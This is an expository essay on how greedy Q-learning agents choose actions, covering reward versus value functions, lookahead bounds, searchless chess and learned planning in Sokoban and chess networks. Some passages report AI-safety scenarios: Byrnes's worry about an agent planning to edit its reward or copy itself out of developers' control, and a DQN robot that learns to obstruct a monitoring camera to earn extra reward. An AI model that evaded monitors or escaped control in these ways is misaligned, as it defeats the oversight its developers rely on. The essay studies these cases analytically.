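In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that an agent that plans with a learned model of the world generally judges plans by its learned value function rather than by the true reward function. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but Byrnes expects the two to diverge in unfamiliar situations, which an agent that invents new plans will often encounter. The reward can correct the value function after the agent has carried out a plan, but this is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or to copy itself out of the developers' control.

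His clearest example is that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward function would respond very positively to the drug, but their value function assigns a low value to the plan of taking it, so they don't take it. Some people even take medication that blocks the rewarding effects of alcohol or opioids, which in effect changes the reward function to agree with the value function.

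One objection is that a value function is supposed to solve the planning problem defined by the reward and the environment, not to equal the reward. In this case, solving that problem means satisfying the Bellman equation.

This objection is correct, and it gives us a better way to state Byrnes's concern. After the swap, we should compare the frozen table with the new Q\* instead of with the new rewards. The agent walks the wrong way because its value for stepping left from A is 0 when it should be 1.

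The corridor agent can't make the kind of plan that worries Byrnes, because it can't predict the result of any action. But his example shows that an agent can ignore a change in reward for reasons other than habit. Suppose a planner has come to value leaving by the right exit for its own sake. If told that the left exit now gives a reward, it might understand and still go right, just as someone can know that a drug would feel good and still refuse it. Unlike the frozen agent, the planner would adapt if someone reversed the controls.

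The two tests together distinguish four kinds of agent. In each case, the agent has been told about the change but has had no chance to learn from experience.

| Agent | Payoffs swapped | Controls reversed, original payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that seeks reward | Goes to the left exit | Adapts and reaches the right exit |
| Planner that values the right exit itself | Goes to the right exit | Adapts and reaches the right exit |
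| Successor representation | Goes left from A, no preference in B or C | Goes the wrong way |
| Frozen greedy agent | Goes to the right exit | Goes the wrong way |

The second agent is the clearest example of an agent with its own goal, different from its reward. An observer who ran only the first test would confuse it with the greedy agent.

*Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human preferences are largely the output of something like a critic. A commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite a person's reward system even if the person didn't want it, and argued that the actor holds the information about not wanting it. The post's author replied that the critic is directly in charge when people consider the consequences of a plan, though it may play no part when they act from habit. This disagreement doesn't arise for a greedy agent, because it has no actor and any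 learned aversion has to be in its values.

### Values in how an agent divides up situations

The discussion so far has treated the agent's list of states as fixed. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of what people value lies in how they divide the world into states and options.

For example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who sees no significance in keeping meat and dairy separate. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, which can lead to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, because her old values survive in the options she considers.

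Another character, Hamza, always picks the option that helps birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single-pane with double-pane and chooses double-pane because they are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he doesn't compare windows by coating when he chooses. According to Aronowitz, Hamza's explicit values favor birds, but the way he divides up his options does not.

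Aronowitz doesn't extend this to every artificial agent. Suppose engineers build a robot to escape from hedge mazes. They first choose a reward for escaping quickly, and then choose the simplified map c that maximizes

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where U(π<sub>c</sub>) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with that map, and C(c) is the cost of using it. VOR stands for "value of representation". The map reflects the reward and adds no values of its own. Human divisions have other sources. In one study, French speakers watching videos were more likely than German speakers to report that a new event had begun when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion.

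An agent's performance on the devaluation test also depends on how it divides up situations. Suppose a lamp shows which exit has the reward, and the reward changes sides between episodes during training. A table with an entry for each combination of square and lamp position has twelve values instead of six. After training, an agent with this table goes to whichever exit the lamp indicates, so it responds to a swap immediately, even with its values frozen. An agent that records only the square can't do this, although both agents choose greedily and received the same rewards.

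By Aronowitz's reasoning, the lamp doesn't add a value if the engineers included it to help the agent collect reward. But the lamp shows that an agent can pass the test by looking up values for a change it met in training. A proper test needs a change that is new to the agent, as the illness was for the rats.

### Belief or desire

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. A belief that doesn't match should change, while a desire that doesn't match gives the person a reason to change the world.

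Action values in Q-learning are like beliefs in that the update revises them to fit what happened. If stepping right from C stops leading to reward, for example, the update lowers that action's value. The same values also act like desires, because greedy selection picks the action with the highest value.

Chandra Sripada's valuationism seems to combine the two roles. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, summarizes it as the view that minds contain simple, non-conceptual representations that indicate expected value and steer behavior. Cached values fit this description well, but they aren't enough to make behavior goal-directed, because an extensively trained rat can have them and still work for food it doesn't want.

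A related debate concerns valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience. Carruthers (2023) contrasts evaluativism, which holds that valence represents how good or bad something is, with imperativism, which treats it as more like a command. Action values are easier to understand as evaluations, because they can be wrong about future reward in a way that a command can't. If we add 5 to both values in square B, the agent makes the same choice there, but both values are now wrong.

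In reinforcement learning, reward is usually both the signal that updates values and the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles. He argues that natural minds aim at a further quantity, which he calls basic value, rather than at reward signals. The signals only provide evidence about basic value, just as signals from the retina provide evidence about how far away an object is.

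This offers an explanation for why reasoning can change what people want. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without having eaten it. De Font-Reaulx also argues that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't artificially stimulate its own reward signal, because that would create misleading evidence.

A plain Q-learning agent has neither feature. It can't revise a value by reasoning about calories, and it would learn from a tampered reward signal just as it would from any other. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning still converges on basic value if the signal is correct on average, but not if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

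The devaluation test counts against treating cached values as ordinary beliefs. Someone who believes that pressing a lever is worthwhile because it produces food should change their mind on learning that the food is bad. The frozen agent can't make this inference because its values don't record why an action is worthwhile.

It is also hard to say what a cached value would be a desire for. The corridor agent doesn't pursue the reward when the reward moves, and it doesn't pursue the right exit when the controls change. A desire to step right for its own sake would explain everything the frozen agent does, but it wouldn't explain why an agent that is still learning stops stepping right from C after a single unrewarded exit. An agent that wanted the step itself would have no reason to stop.

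An action value is therefore closer to a belief about future reward than to a desire, though the agent can revise it only through experience of its actions. The rule of choosing the action with the highest value works most like a desire. Engineers wrote that rule, and it favors no particular outcome.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives a different argument for agency, based on how systems are trained. Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not, although both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, so it produces systems that use the effects of their outputs on later inputs to perform well over a whole episode.

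The corridor agent meets this standard. Its value for stepping right from A is high because the step leads to squares from which the agent can reach the reward. Butlin's distinction also helps distinguish DQN from image classifiers, since a classifier's label normally doesn't affect the next image.

Swapping the exits doesn't change how the agent learned its values, so a standard based on training would presumably still count it as an agent afterward. The same standard would also count a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. That standard seems reasonable if we want to know what the behavior is for. But to predict what the agent will do after the swap, we need to know what its values depend on now, and we can't determine that from its training history.

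## How training and the network do the work of looking ahead

A greedy agent compares its actions only once before each move, but its choices can reflect rewards many steps away. In the corridor, it steps right from A even though that step gives no reward and the reward is two steps further on. Training can produce this foresight by updating the stored values of earlier actions to reflect later rewards. The network that computes the values may also perform some lookahead each time it runs.

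### Exact values make planning unnecessary

The Bellman equation expresses the value of an action through the values available one step later. If we substitute the equation into itself, we can push the comparison as far into the future as we like. In an environment without randomness, h steps give

$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_h}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^h Q^*(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

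A planner computes the right-hand side by trying every sequence of actions, adding up the rewards along the way and using Q\* to score what remains. The greedy agent reads the left-hand side from its table. For "A, right" in the corridor, the table has 0.81. Looking two steps ahead gives 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, and following the route through the exit also gives 0.81, because the reward of 1 arrives on the third step.

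With exact values, a planner that searches to the end of the episode picks the same action as an agent that compares two numbers, except perhaps when actions tie. This also holds in random environments if the planner averages over outcomes and chooses its later actions after seeing them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that an agent with Q\* therefore needs no model to act optimally. The equality holds only while the rewards and dynamics stay as they were in training.

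### Lookahead when the values are wrong

Looking further ahead can help when learned values are inexact, as they usually are. Suppose an agent knows the rules of its environment and has an estimate V̂ of each state's value, with an error of at most e in any state. It looks one step ahead by choosing the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning with learned values, gives the standard result that this agent's return is at most 2γe / (1 − γ) below the optimum.

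We can extend this to h steps. Searching h steps ahead amounts to applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to V̂ a total of h − 1 times, and then looking one step ahead with the result. Each application multiplies the largest possible error by γ, because the equation discounts the next state's value. The last step therefore uses values with an error of at most γ<sup>h−1</sup>e, and the bound becomes

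$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma^h e}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the maximum loss is 1.8 for one step of lookahead, 0.70 for ten steps and 0.08 for thirty. If the best possible return is 1, the one-step bound guarantees nothing. An agent that chooses greedily among Q-values doesn't look ahead, so its bound is the same formula with h = 0.

In practice, one extra step can matter much more than the bound suggests. Suppose the corridor agent knows the layout but estimates the values of A, B and C as 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, when they are really 0.81, 0.9 and 1. From B, looking one step ahead gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 for left and 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 for right. The agent steps left into A, steps right again because the left exit gives no reward, and moves back and forth between the two squares forever. Looking two steps ahead from B, it uses the actual reward at the right exit, worth 0.9,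 instead of the wrong estimate for C. No route to the left scores above 0.729, so the agent goes right.

This assumes the agent's model is correct. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a related bound for learned models, with extra terms for errors in the model and for failing to find the best action sequence. Longer lookahead reduces the harm from wrong values, but errors in the model also accumulate over more steps.

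In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) shows that one-step lookahead is a step of Newton's method applied to the Bellman equation. Newton's method improves a guess at an equation's solution by replacing the curve with its tangent at that guess and solving the tangent's equation instead. Here the guess is the estimate V̂, and the improved solution is the true value of the resulting policy. Newton's method shrinks errors very quickly near the right answer, so even one step can produce a nearly optimal policy from a mediocre estimate.

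Bertsekas illustrates this with problems in which costs are quadratic. Suppose a cart at distance x from its target can move by any amount u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost is about 1.618x². If the agent estimates this minimum as 2x², which is 24% too high, one-step lookahead moves the cart two-thirds of the remaining distance each time. The actual total cost is then 1.625x², only 0.4% above the minimum.

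One-step lookahead still fails if the estimate is bad enough. If the agent estimates all future costs as zero, moving adds an immediate cost with no estimated benefit, so the agent leaves the cart where it is and the costs add up forever. Two-step lookahead with the same estimate brings the total cost to only 3% above the minimum. Bertsekas notes that with finitely many states and actions and discounted future costs, long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the estimate is.

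He concludes that the online lookahead step mostly determines how good the policy is, and that offline training "plays a secondary role by comparison". This conclusion doesn't apply to a DQN agent. His one-step lookahead uses a model to compute where each action leads, so it combines the value estimate with correct information about the environment. A Q-network has to approximate the result of that calculation too, and the agent compares actions using these approximations directly, including their errors.

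### The robot that blocks a camera

A greedy agent can also learn behavior that looks like a deliberate plan. In 2015, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a toy problem in which a robot pushes blocks around a small grid. The robot earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole at the end of the bottom row. Its designers want only one block in the hole, so a camera monitors that row and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. But the robot can obstruct the camera by leaving a block in the bottom row, and then push several others into the hole.

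*DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an implementation with a 5-by-7 grid and six blocks. Each block that enters the hole gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Pushing in a block in full view therefore earns 0.8 on average, and pushing in several behind an obstruction earns an average of 0.8 per block.

The DQN agent has no model of the camera. It starts by acting at random and sometimes leaves a block in the bottom row before pushing another into the hole. The episode then continues and more rewards can follow. As Q-learning carries the value of those rewards back to earlier moves, obstructing the camera can come to have the highest value even though it earns no reward itself.

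According to the write-up, the agent "seems to learn" to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions and, by 30,000, to push a block into the bottom row first. This is an informal observation without success rates, and the write-up says it is hard to tell what the network is doing. Still, the mechanism is ordinary Q-learning, and the write-up notes that even a tabular agent could find the strategy given enough time. The only foresight the robot needs is in its learned values, though an observer could easily conclude that it understands surveillance and has planned to evade it.

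### How much search adds to learned values

Comparing a game program's full strength with that of its network alone shows how much foresight the network gained from training. In the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, the full system had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, so search added over 2,000 points. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one.

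That comparison adds search to a policy, whereas a greedy agent chooses by values. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested both kinds of choice in chess with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. In the value-only version, the program scores the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best score. This is one-step lookahead using the rules of chess.

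| Program | Policy network alone | One step ahead with the value network | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing moves by value beats choosing them by the policy network in both programs, but it takes more computation because the network has to evaluate every legal move. Tree search adds 478 points more for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, so the searching version should score about 93% or 94% against the version that looks one step ahead.

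Search contributes less in many other environments. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed and modified parts of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that searches using a learned model. In most environments, search helped most during training, by producing better targets for the policy and more informative data. Simple, shallow planning often did as well as more complex planning. When they tested agents in new situations, search helped only slightly, and only if the learned model was highly accurate.

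Search helps more in chess, probably because the rules are exact and a single overlooked reply can lose the game. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require much sophisticated reasoning.

Search can even make an agent worse. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with an environment in which one action moves the agent along a chain toward a reward, and every other action traps it permanently. Suppose a planner with a perfect model and perfect values samples m random sequences of n actions, with A actions to choose from at each step. The probability that it finds a sequence worth anything is

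$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions to choose from at each step, 1,000 randomly sampled sequences have a 63% chance of including the one correct sequence if it is three actions long, but only about a one in ten million chance if it is ten actions long. An agent that acted greedily on the learned values would always advance, because it would only need to compare ten actions at each state.

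Chang and colleagues also studied two agents whose learned models are about equally accurate. Search improved TD-MPC2 on nearly all of the simulated control tasks, but adding the same search procedure to MR.Q, Fujimoto and colleagues' model-free algorithm, consistently lowered its performance. Chang and colleagues attribute the problem to overestimated values. Search picks actions that the learned policy would not have taken, so the value function had little training on them and scores some too highly. Using the lowest estimate from several value functions corrected this. The resulting agent outperformed leading methods, both those that use search and those that don't, across more than 50 tasks.

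### Chess without search

In their main experiment, Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess if it only scores moves and picks the best. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion action values, each an estimate of the chance of winning after a move. Computing them on a single processor would have taken about 8,864 days.

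They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these values. The network takes a position and one move as input, and outputs probabilities for 128 equal ranges of winning percentage. The program averages the ranges, weighted by their probabilities, to get a single value. It repeats this for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value. The training is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, so the foresight comes from Stockfish's search, whereas Q-learning would have to build it up from experience. This approach is a large-scale case of amortized optimization.

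The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required finding the entire winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings may not be comparable between humans and programs, that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, the network was again rated 2299, while Stockfish was rated 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used to label the data. Training had captured much, but far from all, of what the search could do.

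They also compared three things a network could learn to predict: the value of each move, the value of each position, and the move Stockfish considers best. The last trains a policy by imitation. The comparison used smaller networks with 9 million parameters, and the ratings below are relative to the policy's.

| Training target | Rating advantage, same number of games | Rating advantage, same number of examples |
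|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 0 | 0 |

The same games provide about 30 times as many move values as positions, because a position usually has many legal moves. With equal numbers of examples, predicting move values was no better than predicting position values, but both beat imitation by about 250 points. Ruoss and colleagues think imitation may do worse because the network learns only from the best moves. A network trained on values also learns how bad poor moves are.

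Training on values never corrects the network's scores for illegal moves, because Stockfish evaluates only legal ones. If the program had picked the highest-scoring of all 1,968 possible move codes, its choice would have been legal in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions, compared with 99.5% for the imitating network. In play, a separate program supplies the list of legal moves.

### Failing to finish won games

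The network sometimes failed to win when it was far ahead. The training data list a 100% chance of winning whenever Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, whether the mate takes three moves or thirty. Many moves in a winning position can therefore fall in the top range and get nearly the same score.

In one game, the network could force mate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. It would still have won by continuing that line. But it chooses each move without any record of its earlier ones, so it may start one winning line and then switch to another. In a long game, each extra move is another chance to make a mistake, and some games the network was winning ended in draws or losses.

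As in the corridor without discounting, the faster route scores no higher. A discount of 0.99 per move would make mate in three worth 0.970 and mate in five worth 0.951. These values fall in different ranges among the 128, so an accurate enough network could tell them apart.

Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gives all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirms this. The program thus relies on a search engine for the consistency that the learned values lack, but only in positions that are already won.

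The program needs another rule for draws by repetition. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains only the current position, not how often it has occurred. When a move would complete the repetition, the program sets that move's value to 50%. The agent still can't predict such a draw several moves ahead. Training can't fix this, because the value depends on earlier positions that aren't in the input.

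### A tree search inside the Q-function

So far, the network has been a function that stores the results of earlier computation. But a network performs many operations each time it runs, and some of these could amount to planning. Engineers can build this in deliberately. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, replaced the last layers of a DQN-style network with a small tree search:

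1. An encoder turns the screen image into a list of numbers that represents the current state.
2. A learned transition function predicts, for each action, the list that would represent the next state. The network applies it again to each prediction until the tree reaches a chosen depth.
3. Other learned functions predict the reward for each action and the value of each state in the tree.
4. The network passes these numbers back up the tree to produce one Q-value for each action available now.

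In the simplest version, the last step is the Bellman equation applied to predicted states:

$$Q(z,a) = \hat{r}(z,a) + \gamma \max_{b} Q(z',b)$$

Here z is a state and z′ is the predicted next state. At the bottom of the tree, the network uses a predicted state value instead of the maximum. With four actions and a depth of two, it predicts 4 + 16 = 20 future states before it outputs four Q-values. The agent then takes an ordinary argmax over those values.

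TreeQN replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favors higher values. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the average is about 0.73. This lets training adjust the predictions along every branch instead of only the best one.

TreeQN outperformed a comparable DQN agent on a box-pushing task and several Atari games. But its tree doesn't necessarily simulate the real environment. Training adjusts all the tree's parts together to improve the final Q-values, so a predicted state only has to be useful for that purpose. Farquhar and colleagues found that extra training to predict rewards helped, but the extra training they tried for predicting states did not. They acknowledge that TreeQN can also be seen as a tree-shaped model-free network. Their other design, ATreeC, converts the tree's outputs into action probabilities to produce a policy.

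### Planning in Sokoban agents

Networks can also learn to plan without a built-in search tree. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) to play Sokoban. The network keeps a grid of numbers that lines up with the board and updates it several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels, compared with 57% for ATreeC.

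Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioral signs of planning: generalizing to new layouts, learning from limited data and performing better with more computation time. The DRC agent showed all three. In a later replication, having the network process the first image ten times before moving raised its success rate by 4.7%. A large collection of learned habits might conceivably produce the same behavior, so other researchers looked inside the network.

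Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a DRC agent. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Both did much better than probes given only the board, and their predictions improved when the agent had extra time to compute. When connected, the predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

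A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited these plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. When they edited the agent's own route, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size did so in about 30% of attempts. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, against 4% to 32% for random changes. This is strong evidence that the stored routes guide behavior. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from individual examples in which the agent dropped a blocked or inferior route.

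Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the algorithm. They found channels (grids of numbers covering the board) in which activity on a square means that a box or the agent will move from that square in a certain direction. Erasing what 59 such channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

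The network's learned weights extend a route one square at a time in the direction of travel, so they encode part of a model of how moves work. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a route and erases it, which lets the network drop routes that lead to dead ends. When there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins, roughly as in an argmax.

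Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to a Q-function because it spreads backward from targets and determines which move wins. But it doesn't represent discounted reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the channels don't record length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

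They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which would show that ordinary training can produce one. There is a strong case that the agent learned to search. Unlike DQN's argmax, its procedure developed during training, and it builds candidate routes and removes bad ones. It is less clear that the network explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires. Targets start routes and obstacles erase them, but the network has no score for route length, and its preference for short routes comes from how the search runs.

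### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban's board suits a network that works on a grid, so evidence from another game is useful. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a Leela network with 109 million parameters, using only its policy output and no external search. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each, they looked for information about the third move in the sequence, which the player makes after the opponent's reply.

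First, the researchers replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this to the square where the third move would land, the correct first move became much less likely, with an average drop equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to squares with no special role in the puzzle had much less effect.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing a single connection in it, one number among about 1.5 million similar ones, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

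These results show that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one, at least in difficult tactical positions. Many of the puzzles involve sacrifices. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines, a process they would call search.

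Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also found evidence that it considers several lines of play, although how it looks ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network, so the ability to look ahead doesn't guarantee that look-ahead decides the move.

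### Which networks output values

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from networks that choose actions with a policy.

| Network | Output that chooses the action | Planning inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with the camera | Action values | Not examined |
| Ruoss and colleagues' main chess network | Action values | Not examined |
| TreeQN | Action values | Built in by engineers |
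| ATreeC | Action probabilities | Built in by engineers |
| DRC | Action probabilities | Learned |
| Leela's policy network | Move probabilities | Learned look-ahead |

DRC and Leela also output a state value. In DRC, this value serves only to train the policy. Leela's full program uses it in tree search, but Jenner and colleagues turned that search off. In both networks, the policy and value outputs share most of their layers, so plans that form in those layers could inform the values too. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that DRC estimates the value by counting the squares on its planned routes.

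A network trained only to output action values could therefore plausibly learn to look ahead too. Hubinger and colleagues predicted this for a DQN agent that could play chess well. The searchless chess network is the nearest test case. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela's network in architecture and strength, so it may also look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues found that, with the number of parameters held fixed, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of puzzles and a two-layer network solved 54.7%. This hints at lookahead, because the extra layers may have helped by leaving room for more steps of calculation. But deeper networks often perform better for other reasons, and doubling the depth to 32 layers brought no further gain.

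## How errors in the values change the choice

Learned values are never exact, but a greedy agent's errors affect what it does only if they change which action scores highest.

### The action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. Errors change the choice only if they close this gap. The smallest errors that can do this underestimate the best action and overestimate the second best, each by half the gap.

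| Square | Best action | Other action | Action gap | Error needed in both values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 | 0.0855 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.095 |

The smallest gap is in B, so no set of errors below 0.0855 changes any choice in the corridor. Slightly larger errors can keep the agent from ever reaching the reward. If the score for stepping right from B is 0.09 too low and the score for stepping left is 0.09 too high, the agent compares 0.81 with 0.819 and steps left. In A it steps right again, so it moves back and forth between the two squares forever. Errors of 0.4 in both of A's values would not change the choice there, because right would still score higher than left, 0.41 to 0.4.

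The gap also measures the cost of a mistake. A single step left from B costs 0.171 if the agent chooses correctly afterwards, but a frozen agent repeats the mistake whenever it returns to B. The performance-difference lemma gives the total cost. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) proves a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With discounting, the lemma is

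$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)\right]$$

Each term is the value the agent gives up with one choice in a state it actually visits. The term is zero whenever the agent picks an optimal action, no matter how wrong its scores are. The pacing agent makes its mistake on every second step, so starting from B it loses 0.171 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.171 / 0.19 = 0.9, which is the entire optimal value of B.

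### How much a given error can cost

The same reasoning explains the bound on the loss of an agent that chooses greedily among Q-values without looking ahead. If no action value is off by more than e, a wrong action can win only if its true value is within 2e of the best. An agent that gives up 2e on every step loses at most

$$2e + 2e\gamma + 2e\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

Singh and Yee prove this bound for Q-learning in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). It shows that small errors can't cause arbitrarily large losses, but it can be far larger than the actual loss. With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1, the whole reward in the corridor. The actual loss is 0, because errors of 0.05 are too small to close any of the gaps.

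Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. With a discount factor of 0.1, the reward at the right exit would be worth 0.01 from A, so an agent that paced forever and never reached the exit would lose only 0.01.

People who train these agents often find that they perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explains this with a bound that depends on how common small gaps are. The expected loss is at most proportional to

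$$\left(\max_{s,a}\,|\hat{Q}(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)|\right)^{1+\zeta}$$

where ζ is zero or more, and is larger in problems where small gaps are rarer. If ζ is 1, making the values ten times as accurate makes the bound a hundred times smaller. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the underlying trade-off. Where the gap is large, a wrong choice is costly but unlikely, and where it is small, a wrong choice is likely but cheap.

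In *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, Kolomeytsev (2026) proves a related result for agents that learn state values and use a model to look one step ahead, and gives a matching example to show that its exponent can't be improved. In another example, errors in the scores keep the loss above zero indefinitely.

### Widening the gap

Gaps tend to be small when an agent acts many times a second, because each action makes little difference. If we divide each step in the corridor into ten smaller ones and adjust the discount factor so that the whole trip is discounted as before, the gap in B falls from 0.171 to about 0.019. One wrong step now reduces the return by less, but an error of 0.01 is enough to make the agent take wrong steps repeatedly.

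*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state. The penalty in that state is set so that eating once and then abstaining has a value of −ε, compared with 0 for always abstaining. An error of about ε, the gap between these values, makes the agent eat at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy.

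The standard value of eating assumes that the agent will abstain afterwards, but a greedy agent that eats once will eat again whenever it is in the same state. Bellemare and colleagues changed the update to account for this. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the new update assumes that the agent will repeat the action. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the value of eating from −ε to about −1.8ε and does not change the best action's value, so only a larger error can reverse the choice.

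They tested the new update on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal a kilometer away, adjusting its controls every hundredth of a second. Early policies circled the goal forever under the standard update, but the bicycle soon learned to reach it under the new one. Replacing only DQN's learning rule with one of their gap-widening updates also produced significantly better Atari agents.

### Why a maximum favors overestimates

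Taking a maximum also introduces a bias of its own, even if the individual errors average out to zero. Suppose m actions have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. The action with the highest estimate will usually be one whose error is positive. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, show that the winner's expected error is

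$$e\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The maximization bias is greatest when the actions tie, at 0.33e for two actions, 0.82e for ten and 0.89e for the 18 joystick actions that DQN may have to compare. It vanishes when the action gap is at least 2e, because errors of at most e can't then change which action is chosen. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be worse in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

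The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors aren't random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) show this for any set of errors that average zero across m equally good actions. If the mean squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

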